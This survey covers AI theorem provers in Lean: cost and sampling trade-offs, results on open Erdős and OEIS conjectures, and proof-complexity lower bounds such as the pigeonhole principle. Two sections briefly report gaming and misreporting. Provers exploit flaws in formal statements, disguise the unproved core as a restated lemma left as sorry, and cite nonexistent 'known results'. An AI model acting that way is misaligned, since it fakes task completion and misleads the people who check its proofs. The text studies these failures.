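A user with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Moalla and colleagues tested this on five problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 16 attempts at each. Single long attempts reached a success rate of 82.5 per cent at an average spend of $138, including failures. Groups of three parallel attempts, all stopped at the first proof, needed $202 to do at least as well. A long attempt can change approach and still build on its earlier work, which a new attempt cannot do. At larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached success rates that single attempts did not. The five problems were also a favourable selection, since h1 and both systems it was compared with had solved each of them at least once. On a sixth problem, all 16 h1 attempts ended when Lean timed out.

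Repeated sampling has steeply diminishing returns. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialized 32-billion-parameter model at several sample sizes.

| Samples per problem | miniF2F solved (of 244) | PutnamBench solved (of 672) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 89.8% | 48 |
| 64 | not reported | 59 |
| 1,024 | 92.6% | 88 |
| 2,048 | 93.0% | 93 |

On miniF2F, 64 times as many samples raised the solve rate from 89.8 to 93.0 per cent (219 to 227 problems). The first 219 proofs took at most 36 samples each on average, counting failed ones. The next eight took more than 4,000 each on average, since the 17 problems that stayed unsolved alone used about 34,000 further samples.

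The formula for independent attempts helps explain this. A problem with success chance P per attempt usually needs about 1/P attempts, so going from 32 samples to 2,048 mainly adds problems whose P lies between about 1/32 and 1/2,048. Only about 3 per cent of miniF2F seems to fall in that range. For most of the rest, P is either so high that 32 samples are enough or so low that 2,048 are too few. On PutnamBench, where the model solved a much smaller share of problems with 32 samples, the same increase nearly doubled the number solved.

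Repairing failed proofs doesn't always beat sampling new ones. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 independent samples with 32 rounds of repair on 14 models. On average, repair scored 7.7 percentage points higher than sampling on miniF2F but 1.4 points lower on miniCTX, a benchmark whose theorems depend on definitions from surrounding Lean projects. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 28. Each test had only 50 problems, so one problem changes a score by two points.

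The success of a repair seems to depend heavily on which failed proof the model starts from. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, took ten failed proofs of one theorem and ran five separate repair sessions from each. Some usually led to a correct proof within a few revisions, while others hardly ever did. Their search program therefore keeps the most promising version so far and starts again when several revisions in a row bring no progress. Across seven Lean projects, the share of theorems it solved was 12.8 percentage points higher than with 32 independent samples, and it used 21.9 per cent fewer model calls.

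### When to give up

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, studied the decision to abandon a failing attempt on its own. Their lemma-proposing agent replaces the usual fixed policy, a set number of attempts per part of the proof, with a rule. It estimates q, the chance that the next attempt will succeed, and c, its cost, and continues only while

q − λc > 0.

The user chooses λ, the smallest chance of success per unit of cost that justifies another attempt. The estimate of c, the cost of an attempt, is the average for earlier attempts on the same part. A simple statistical model estimates q, the chance that the attempt succeeds, from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied Lean's error messages are.

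Computation is estimated as the number of output tokens multiplied by the size of the model, which is closer to actual computation than price is. The rule reduces this figure by 28.2 per cent on average over a range of solve rates. At one typical setting, the agent used 29 per cent less computation and solved 43.7 per cent of the problems instead of 44.0 per cent. The reduction depends on which problems are in the test set. Over 16 random divisions of the data, the average reduction was 24.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19.0 to 29.2.

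A version of the rule that knew the true success chance for each part saved 71.9 per cent, so the fixed policy evidently uses most of its computation on parts that this prover is unlikely to prove. The chance may be low because a proposed lemma is false, because it is true but has only long proofs, or because it has a short proof that the model keeps failing to find. The rule saves money in all three cases and doesn't distinguish between them.

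The study used 85 theorems that a larger model from the same family had already proved, so each had a proof short enough for a language model to write out. To test many policies with little compute, the researchers generated the proof attempts in advance and simulated each policy's decisions.

### 1,325 theorems about Rust programs

Program verification is closer to everyday engineering than contest mathematics is. VeriContest is a public collection of 1,007 short Rust programs, mostly solutions to programming puzzles, each with a precise specification of what it should do. Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems.

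Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for $1,792, or $1.35 each. In a second run, OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over where it failed. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus the other 179, at a recorded cost of $643, or about $0.48 per theorem. Theorems that reached Opus cost about 9 per cent more than in the first run because their cost included Luna's failed attempts, but the savings on the other theorems were much larger than this added cost.

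The $643 figure understates the cost of the second run because it omits 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions, which left no usage records. If those sessions cost about as much as the recorded ones, the total was at most around $764, or $0.58 per theorem. The second run was also slower, with a median proof time of 32 minutes compared with about three in the first, although the 32 minutes include interruptions and restarts.

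VeriContest reported that the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, proved only 13.95 per cent of the programs correct in Verus, a different verification system, with a single answer and no chance to revise. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, allowing up to ten tries, it solved 49, 18 of them on the first try. The jump from 14 per cent to 100 therefore comes largely from a newer model and the chance to revise, so it is poor evidence that Lean proofs are easier to find than Verus ones.

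### What a dollar measures

The cheapest PutnamBench results also show that price is only loosely related to computation. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that solved 670 of the 672 problems at $0.17 per problem, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with no special training for Lean. For other systems that solve at least 99 per cent, most reported costs are between $3.52 and $74 per problem. h1 had earlier solved 670 with GPT-5.5 at $9.17 per problem.

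EUREKA ran on an academic supercomputer, so its $0.17 is an estimate, which its developers calculated from DeepSeek's off-peak token prices. A system from the company NEAR AI, also built on DeepSeek models, had the same reported cost of $0.17 at DeepSeek's earlier prices. The same run would cost $0.49 at the rates used for EUREKA. EUREKA's figure would rise to $0.45 if cached input cost ten times as much, because 97 per cent of the tokens in its successful searches were cached.

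A list price reflects the provider's profit margin and commercial strategy as well as the cost of hardware and electricity, so it can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips or a decision to compete harder for customers. *AutoformBench* (2026), a Lean benchmark with a cap of $200 per problem, warns that its dollar figures are not "hardware-normalized compute". Token prices also leave out some of the work. The cost formula in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) excludes the hardware that runs Lean and searches its library. For EUREKA this omission is small, at least in terms of time, because Lean took about 9 per cent of the running time and the language model 86 per cent.

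Prices cause the least trouble when researchers compare two loops that run the same model, because most of these factors then cancel out. Random variation remains, because most h1 configurations had only one run per problem. When Moalla and colleagues ran a test of 23 theorems four times, the model solved 7, 6, 8 and 6. Chance could easily explain a difference of 598 solves to 597, but not one of 69 to 18.

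### Remembered proofs and selected problems

A model that saw a proof in training may do little more than write it out, which makes the search appear to take little compute. Leang and colleagues tested for this by altering the miniF2F statements. All five models they evaluated did worse on the altered versions, and their own 32-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8 to 85.0 per cent. The drop may not be due to memorization alone, since some alterations generalize the statement and may make it harder.

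Problems that appeared after a model was trained are better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in h1 for about $8 each, and GPT-5.2 proved all 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition for $565 in total. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain either result. VeriContest is an intermediate case because no Lean proofs of its theorems existed, but the Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 was released. The model may have reused a key idea from one of them.

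Benchmarks also tend to select statements with proofs of manageable length, and using new problems doesn't change that. Contest organizers set problems that a student can solve in a few hours. FATE-X draws on algebra that mathematicians already know, and each VeriContest program comes with a finished Verus proof. The longest Lean proof that h1 found in any of its runs had 7,124 lines. The length of the shortest proof therefore sets only a low minimum cost for these theorems, and nearly all the savings in this section come from reducing search overhead. The experiments provide no evidence about whether other statements have only enormous proofs.

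Even failures on benchmarks reveal little about proof length. EUREKA left 96 theorems unproved in a collection on random processes, and a further one-hour search showed that two of them were false as stated. One of its two failures on PutnamBench was problem A6 from 2021, which h1 had also missed in its main run with GPT-5.5. Moalla and colleagues then made eight more attempts at each of the last two unsolved problems, at an estimated cost of $5,800, nearly as much as the whole main run. Seven of the attempts at the other problem succeeded, after a correction to its statement. Only one of the eight attempts at A6 succeeded, and until then the failed searches could not distinguish it from a theorem with no manageable proof.

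## The record on open problems: success rates and proof lengths

Nearly all benchmark problems have known solutions, so a prover that fails on one has usually missed a proof that exists. An open conjecture may be false, may have only enormous proofs, or may have a one-page proof that nobody has found. In 2026, two groups ran provers on hundreds of open conjectures written in Lean and reported both how many they tried and how many they settled.

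### Few proofs from hundreds of conjectures

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems that Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. Contributors have translated some of them into Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system on all 353 Erdős statements in the library as of early February 2026 and settled nine of them.

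Nexus starts from a Lean file that contains the theorem, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a stand-in for any missing step. Ten copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit partial proofs, read the compiler's errors and pass the remaining gaps to AlphaProof. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by how promising they look, and the search continues mostly from the highest-ranked ones. The search on a problem stopped if 3,000 editing sessions had not produced a proof.

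The researchers didn't choose the 353 problems themselves, but problems that are easy to state in Lean are more likely to be in the library. They filtered their second set much more heavily, using Gemini to pick 500 of 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number sequences. Gemini picked conjectures that seemed interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous. A Lean upgrade ruled out eight of them, and Nexus proved 44 of the remaining 492.

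Moalla and colleagues ran their simple agent loop, h1, on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures. h1 settled eight of them with GPT-5.6 Sol: variants of two Erdős problems, three OEIS conjectures, two conjectures about graphs, and the existence of a certain entangled quantum state.

| System and problem set | Conjectures tried | Settled | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
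| Nexus, OEIS | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| h1, Formal Conjectures | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the targets differ. The count of nine is also a little high. It covers seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts and are counted once for each part, but for problem 12 the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first. Another of the nine is a generalization that Erdős never posed.

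A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Bloom's site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open in October 2025, but Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke warn in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that solutions are scattered across the literature and that mathematicians may have forgotten some of them. Problem 397 was a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Old solutions can distort a success rate. Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, produced 13 results from 700 Erdős conjectures, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that these include solutions it found in the literature. It solved four open problems on its own.

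### Proofs of the wrong statement

A prover that searches for any acceptable proof tends to exploit a mistake in the formal statement before it proves a hard conjecture, because exploiting the mistake is usually easier. Two of the nine Erdős results began with such a mistake. Problems 125 and 741(i) ask about the "density" of a set, and the Lean versions used natural density, the limit of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit doesn't exist for every set, because the share can fluctuate forever without settling. After Nexus settled these versions, the researchers changed the wording to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and Nexus settled the corrected statements too. For the OEIS conjectures, Nexus had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. People then reviewed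 the finished proofs, and the 44 are those that passed.

Moalla and colleagues name ten faulty statements in Formal Conjectures, more than the eight targets they settled. One, a version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, left out a standard condition on the spaces involved, and h1 found a short disproof that depended on the omission. Others let the prover fill in the answer to a question, so it could choose one that made the claim trivial. Two of the eight successes, both about graphs, came only after the researchers repaired the statement.

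### The price of the failures

Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars. That figure excludes the 344 problems Nexus failed to solve, and they acknowledge that finding the tractable problems took a lot of computation. If every problem attempted had cost $300, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure is probably higher, since a successful search stops early and a failed one uses its whole budget.

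The researchers later gave the nine solved problems to a basic version of Nexus, without ranking or AlphaProof, and it solved them all. It was cheaper than the full system on most of them, but on problems 125 and 138 the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much. The test included only problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how either version would do on the other 344.

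The number of gaps in a partial proof is a poor guide to how much of the proof is missing. Some failed proofs looked nearly complete. In a random sample of failures, the highest-ranked attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. The model did this even when told not to. Other attempts relied on "known results" that didn't exist.

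### Erdős problem 125

Let A be the set of sums of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), B the same for powers of 4, and A + B the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B. Problem 125, which dates from 1996, is whether A + B has positive lower density, meaning that for all large N it contains at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

Nexus proved that it doesn't. The proof uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are almost equal, where M is the smaller of the two. Any sum in A + B splits into M times a smaller member of A + B, plus a remainder. Because the digits are only 0 and 1, the low-order parts of the numbers from A and B are less than about M/2 and M/3 respectively. The remainder can therefore take only about five-sixths as many values as it would need to fill every gap. Passing to the larger scale multiplies the density by at most 0.99, even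 with generous rounding, and repeating the step drives the density towards zero. The full proof takes about a page.

In one of its attempts, Nexus put most of this argument into a single lemma, which AlphaProof couldn't prove. Gemini split the lemma into three, and AlphaProof proved them all.

The full system succeeded in half of its attempts at problem 125. The basic version succeeded in only 10 per cent of its groups of ten attempts. All 16 attempts by h1, which used the same Gemini model, failed when Lean timed out and h1 couldn't recover. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to the interface between the model and Lean. Anyone who had seen only the h1 results might have wrongly concluded that the problem has no manageable proof.

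### How long the proofs are

AI systems have found some very short proofs. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. A variant of Erdős problem 138 is whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. Nexus proved that it does by showing that the gap is at least k.

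The proof starts with a red-blue colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, giving each a colour that doesn't complete k + 1 equally spaced numbers of that colour. This can fail only if some new number x would extend both a red sequence of k numbers, with spacing r, and a blue one, with spacing b. Each sequence must already include one of the added numbers, so r and b are both less than k. The number x − rb is therefore b steps back from x along the red sequence and r steps back along the blue one. It would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible, so the procedure never fails.

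A more famous example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s. It states that every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split a connected part in two) has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July 2026. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried. The mathematician Noga Alon told Howlett that the proof was surprisingly short.

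Formal versions are longer. A program called LeanMarathon translated two papers on Erdős problems into Lean, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) gives the lengths of the translations. The table compares them with h1's longest proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Origin of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős 1196 | 3,988 | people experimenting with GPT-5.4 |
| Borsuk–Ulam theorem | 7,124 | theorem already known |
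| Erdős 1051 and extensions | 8,513 | Aletheia, then people working with AI |
| Erdős 164 and 1217 | 14,592 | same method as 1196 |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | Alpöge with Claude |

The number of lines in a Lean file depends on both the argument and Lean's library, because the file has to include any background the library lacks.

The first proof a prover finds is often far from the shortest, as with NanoProof. In January 2026, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the mathematician Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on this proof to simplify it and got a new one the same day.

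Mathematicians also shorten proofs themselves, now usually with AI assistance. In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected pattern of the prime numbers, don't exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford developed one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and others refined it with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A version by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, is three pages long. Barreto wanted to use more elementary methods, and doing so shortened the proof. Three pages of ordinary mathematics can rest on many earlier theorems, so the complete formal proof may be much longer.

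None of these improvements gives a lower bound, since a proof that has stopped shrinking may only be waiting for a better idea.

### The largest searches

The effort spent finding a proof is a poor predictor of its length. For the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI allowed the model up to 64 parallel agents and instructed it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was much larger. Moalla and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running for about 100 years.

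Long searches also occur on problems with known, manageable solutions. One h1 run went through 1,123 rounds of summarizing its progress and starting again before it proved a problem from the 1992 Putnam competition. Another, using the cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash model, took 95 hours to prove a theorem from the algebra benchmark FATE-X. Both runs would have counted as failures with a smaller budget.

### What a success shows

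GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture after mathematicians had failed to find one for 50 years. A short proof had existed all along, so the discovery corrected a belief about the conjecture but didn't shorten any proof.

AI's repeated success in finding manageable proofs of hard conjectures does not show that hard conjectures generally have them, because a search can only find proofs short enough to fit within its limits. Nexus would have had the same nine successes even if each of the 344 Erdős problems it failed on had a shortest proof of 10^30 lines.

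Other kinds of selection bias the record in the same direction. AI companies look for open problems that their models can solve, and successes get more publicity than failures. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems attempted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 claims that AI settled an open problem, 14 of them related to Erdős, and treats them as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of solved problems.

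The successes weaken one argument that open problems need long proofs, which is that experts have tried and failed to solve them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggested to Howlett that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people away, so an easy solution goes unnoticed. Erdős problem 12 fits this account. It had been open since 1970, and several papers had made partial progress. After Nexus solved its first two parts, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would have answered both.

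### What a failure shows

The share of conjectures that a prover settles is the product of two unknowns,

share settled = s × f,

where s is the share of conjectures that have a manageable proof or disproof, and f is the prover's average chance of finding one when it exists. For h1's 236 targets, the product is 3.4 per cent.

With the same model, h1 proved 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. If f were also 0.78 for open conjectures, only about 4 per cent of the targets would have manageable proofs. If f were 0.05, the figure would be 68 per cent. The right value can't be determined from the success rate alone, but the lower one may be closer to the truth, because people solve the conjectures with easy proofs and leave open those on which the usual approaches failed.

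The same two numbers determine how much to learn from a single failure. Let s now be the probability, before the search, that a particular conjecture has a manageable proof. After a failed search, it becomes

s(1 − f) / (1 − sf).

If the probability starts at 50 per cent, a failure by a prover with f = 0.78 lowers it to 18 per cent. A failure by a prover with f = 0.05 lowers it only to 49 per cent.

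Changing the model can change f a lot. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic version of Nexus with two smaller Gemini models, allowing up to 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit, and it solved none of the nine Erdős problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, with about 64 TPU-hours for each problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same basic version of Nexus solved all nine. A later model also proved the permutation-group theorem that h1 had failed to prove in eleven attempts. All of these theorems had manageable proofs that the weaker systems failed to find.

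Some proof attempts fail simply because the conjecture is false. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that accepts either a proof or a disproof, so a system can still succeed on a false conjecture. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each value, so at least two of the three must be false. Because the benchmark accepts disproofs, a conjecture being false is not enough to explain a failure, but a disproof can also be too long to write down.

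### What would count as evidence of a length barrier

The most direct way to show that a particular theorem has no short proof would be to check every possible proof up to some length. That is feasible only for tiny lengths, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^34 strings of 20 symbols.

Researchers could get weaker evidence by calibrating a prover on theorems whose proofs it cannot have seen. They would sort the theorems by the length of the shortest known proof and measure how often the prover finds a proof at each length. If it found proofs for nearly all the theorems with known proofs under 10,000 lines, its failure on a similar conjecture would be evidence against a proof that short. Similarity is hard to judge, though, because a short proof that depends on a strange idea can be harder to find than a long routine one.

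A family of statements that grows with a number n would allow a better test. Researchers could find the shortest proofs by brute force for small n, then use several provers and simplifiers to see how the best known length grows. If it kept doubling each time n rose by one, even with new models, that would suggest a length barrier in that proof system. The runs on open problems don't allow this test because most Erdős problems are single statements with no n to vary. Even a steady pattern could break, since one new lemma might shorten the proofs for every n at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem always needs exponential time in the worst case, also rested largely on the failure to find a faster algorithm, until AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

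## Theorems about proofs that must be long

Mathematicians have proved that some families of formulas have no short proofs in a given proof system. Such a lower bound applies to every program that searches for proofs in that system, including programs nobody has built yet. The best-known example comes from the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

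### The pigeonhole formula

The pigeonhole formula encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit in n holes with no two sharing a hole. For each pigeon i and hole j, the variable p(i,j) means "pigeon i sits in hole j". With three pigeons and two holes (n = 2), the formula has nine clauses.

| Requirement | Clauses |
| --- | --- |
| Every pigeon has a hole | p(1,1) ∨ p(1,2); p(2,1) ∨ p(2,2); p(3,1) ∨ p(3,2) |
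| No two pigeons share hole 1 | ¬p(1,1) ∨ ¬p(2,1); ¬p(1,1) ∨ ¬p(3,1); ¬p(2,1) ∨ ¬p(3,1) |
| No two pigeons share hole 2 | ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(2,2); ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(3,2); ¬p(2,2) ∨ ¬p(3,2) |

In general there are n + 1 clauses of the first kind and n²(n + 1)/2 of the others, or about half a million in total for n = 100.

Resolution can refute the formula by working through sets of holes. For every set S of s holes, it derives a clause meaning that at least one of the first s + 1 pigeons is in a hole outside S. For the empty set, this is the given clause that pigeon 1 has a hole. For the set of all n holes, no holes lie outside S, so the clause is empty and the refutation is complete. Deriving each set's clause from those of smaller sets takes at most n(n + 1) resolution steps, but there are 2^n sets. The refutation takes n(n + 3)2^(n−2) steps in total, which is 10 for n = 2 and about 3 × 10^33 for n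 = 100.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole principle with n holes has at least 2^(cn) clauses, for some constant c above 0. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* notes that the simple refutation is therefore almost the best possible. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) write in *Lecture 20* that resolution "has no clue how to count". It cannot express "any five holes", so a refutation has to deal with each set of five separately.

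A basic CDCL solver produces a resolution refutation, so it needs exponential time on this formula even if a neural network makes every decision perfectly. Learned guidance can still speed up the solver on other formulas.

### Short refutations are narrow

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson (1999), in *Short proofs are narrow*, found a simpler route to Haken's result. They define the *width* of a refutation as the number of literals in its longest clause. Suppose a formula has N variables and at most k literals per clause, and every refutation of it has width at least w. Then every refutation has at least S clauses, where

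log₂ S ≥ (w − k)² / 16N.

A short refutation can always be turned into a narrow one, because it cannot contain many wide clauses. With N variables there are only 2N literals, so some literal appears in at least a w/(2N) share of the clauses with w or more literals. Making that literal true satisfies every clause containing it, and those clauses drop out. After roughly (2N/w) × ln S such choices, where S is the number of clauses in the refutation, no wide clause is left. Undoing each choice adds at most one literal to the width.

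This inequality is useless for the full pigeonhole formula, because N is about n² and some of the given clauses have n literals. The remedy is to pick five holes at random for each pigeon and set that pigeon's other variables to false. Setting variables this way cannot make the shortest refutation longer, so a lower bound for the thinned formula also holds for the full formula. In the thinned formula, N is 5(n + 1) and k is 5.

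The remaining step is to show that some clause is wide. A hole is *private* to a group of pigeons if exactly one pigeon in the group may use it. For some constant ε, the random choice with high probability gives every group of at most r = εn pigeons at least as many private holes as members. The *weight* of a clause is the smallest number of pigeons whose "has a hole" clauses, together with all the no-sharing clauses, imply it.

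- The given clauses have weight 0 or 1.
- The empty clause has weight above r, because any r pigeons do fit. Put one of them in its private hole, remove it from the group and repeat.
- The weight of a derived clause is at most the sum of the weights of the two clauses it came from.

The weight therefore can't jump from r/2 or less to more than r in one step, so some clause C has a weight between the two. Take a smallest group of pigeons that implies C, and suppose that C doesn't mention some hole h that is private to the group. Let i be the pigeon that may use h. Without i, the group no longer implies C, so there is an arrangement in which the other members all have holes and C is false. Now move i into h and remove any outsider already there. C is still false because it doesn't mention h, but every member of the group now has a hole, which contradicts the fact that the group implies C. C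 must therefore mention every private hole, so it has at least r/2 literals. Substituting this width into the inequality gives a lower bound of about 2^(ε²n/320) clauses.

### A definition that shortens the proof

In *extended resolution*, a proof may also introduce new variables as abbreviations for formulas in the existing variables. Stephen Cook used such variables in the 1970s to refute the pigeonhole formula with a polynomial number of clauses.

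Suppose that all n + 1 pigeons do have separate holes. Remove the last pigeon, and if another pigeon sits in the last hole, move it to the hole that has just become free. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Cook's new variables describe the new arrangement:

q(i,j) ↔ p(i,j) ∨ (p(i,n) ∧ p(n+1,j)).

In words, pigeon i ends up in hole j if it was already there, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. Four clauses express each definition. From them, ordinary resolution derives the pigeonhole formula for n − 1 holes, now written with q in place of p. For n = 2, the definitions are

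q(1,1) ↔ p(1,1) ∨ (p(1,2) ∧ p(3,1)) and q(2,1) ↔ p(2,1) ∨ (p(2,2) ∧ p(3,1)).

Resolution then derives q(1,1), q(2,1) and ¬q(1,1) ∨ ¬q(2,1), which together mean that pigeons 1 and 2 are both in hole 1 and that hole 1 cannot hold both. Two more steps give the empty clause.

Each of the roughly n rounds takes on the order of n³ clauses, so the refutation has on the order of n⁴. For n = 100 that is 10⁸, up to a constant factor, compared with 3 × 10³³ for the simple resolution refutation. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) reduced this by hand to the order of n³ clauses, in the standard proof format for SAT solvers. They note that most solvers still take exponential time on the formula.

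A *Frege system* is ordinary textbook propositional logic, in which any formula can be a line of the proof. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of the principle even without definitions to abbreviate formulas. In Lean, a single library theorem covers the principle for every n.

Haken's theorem does not prevent a learned prover from succeeding by proposing a good definition, which no choice of decisions inside resolution can replace.

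### Random formulas

Almost all random formulas are also this hard, not just specially constructed ones. In a random formula, each clause contains three variables chosen at random from a fixed set, each negated with probability one half. A given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^100 × (7/8)^600, or about 0.00002, so nearly every such formula is unsatisfiable.

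Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that if the number of clauses per variable is fixed and high enough to make a random formula almost certainly unsatisfiable, then every resolution refutation of the formula has at least 2^(cn) clauses, with probability approaching 1 as the number of variables n grows. The constant c is above 0 and depends on the number of clauses per variable. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson obtained the same result from their width argument, with clauses in place of pigeons. In a random formula, any small set of clauses contains many variables that occur in only one of them, and these variables take the place of the private holes.

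No amount of training on random 3-SAT can therefore give a basic CDCL solver subexponential refutations of typical large unsatisfiable instances. No one knows of polynomially long refutations in a stronger system either, since Cook's trick has no obvious counterpart here.

The theorem does not apply to satisfiable formulas, where a well-guided solver could in principle guess a satisfying assignment at once, as Buss and Nordström note. It may also be very weak for formulas of practical size. If every refutation had a width of at least a tenth of the number of variables, the width inequality would give a lower bound on refutation length of fewer than 100 clauses for a formula with 10,000 variables, and about 2^625 clauses for one with a million.

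### Stronger proof systems

Lower bounds on proof length are harder to prove for proof systems whose lines can express more. In the table, "superpolynomial" means growing faster than any fixed power of the formula's length.

| Proof system | What one line can express | Best lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | a clause | exponential |
| Resolution over parities | an "or" of claims that some set of variables has an odd (or even) number of true members | exponential |
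| Constant-depth Frege | a formula with a fixed number of alternating layers of "and" and "or" | exponential |
| Constant-depth Frege with parity | the same, with parity as an extra operation | none superpolynomial |
| Frege | any propositional formula | none superpolynomial |
| Extended resolution | a clause that may contain defined variables | none superpolynomial |
| Lean | any mathematical statement | none superpolynomial |

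The second row comes from *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (September 2026), which gives a bound for a version of the formula in which each pigeon's hole is written in binary. With n = 2^ℓ holes and ℓ at least 32, every refutation has more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines. The smallest case covered has about 4.3 billion holes, and the bound there is e^128, or about 4 × 10^55 lines.

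Work on the fourth row has produced partial results. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) covers formulas with only two layers, but the general case has been open since the late 1980s. Theorists knew by then that small circuits built from the same operations cannot compute certain functions, but they have not been able to derive a bound on proof length from this. For Frege systems, *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) reports that every known technique has failed.

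A superpolynomial lower bound on the length of Lean proofs of unsatisfiability would imply one for extended resolution, so it is at least as hard to prove. One can write a checker for extended resolution in Lean, prove it correct once, and then run it on any refutation. If the kernel's computation counts towards proof length, the resulting Lean proof is at most polynomially longer than the refutation.

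Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026), in *Efficient adversaries*, offer a possible reason for the lack of progress. Many lower bounds amount to a strategy in a game between a prover and an adversary. The adversary pretends to have a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula, such as an arrangement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes with no two sharing a hole. The prover has a supposed refutation and asks the adversary which of its lines are true. It starts from the final contradiction, which the adversary must call false, and works back from each false line to the lines it was derived from. The adversary is caught if it calls a line false but calls all the lines behind it true. If the adversary can avoid being caught against every supposed short refutation, the formula has no short refutation.

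For several major lower bounds, including one for constant-depth Frege, Khaniki and colleagues show that an efficient program can play the adversary, though some of these programs take subexponential rather than polynomial time. They then consider extended Frege, which is equivalent in strength to extended resolution, and formulas stating that no small circuit solves SAT. In this case, an efficient adversary would give small circuits that distinguish satisfiable formulas from those with short refutations, and most researchers expect that no such circuits exist. The result concerns only one kind of formula and needs a further, less standard assumption. If that assumption holds, proving a lower bound for these formulas probably requires a different kind of argument from the ones that worked for weaker systems.

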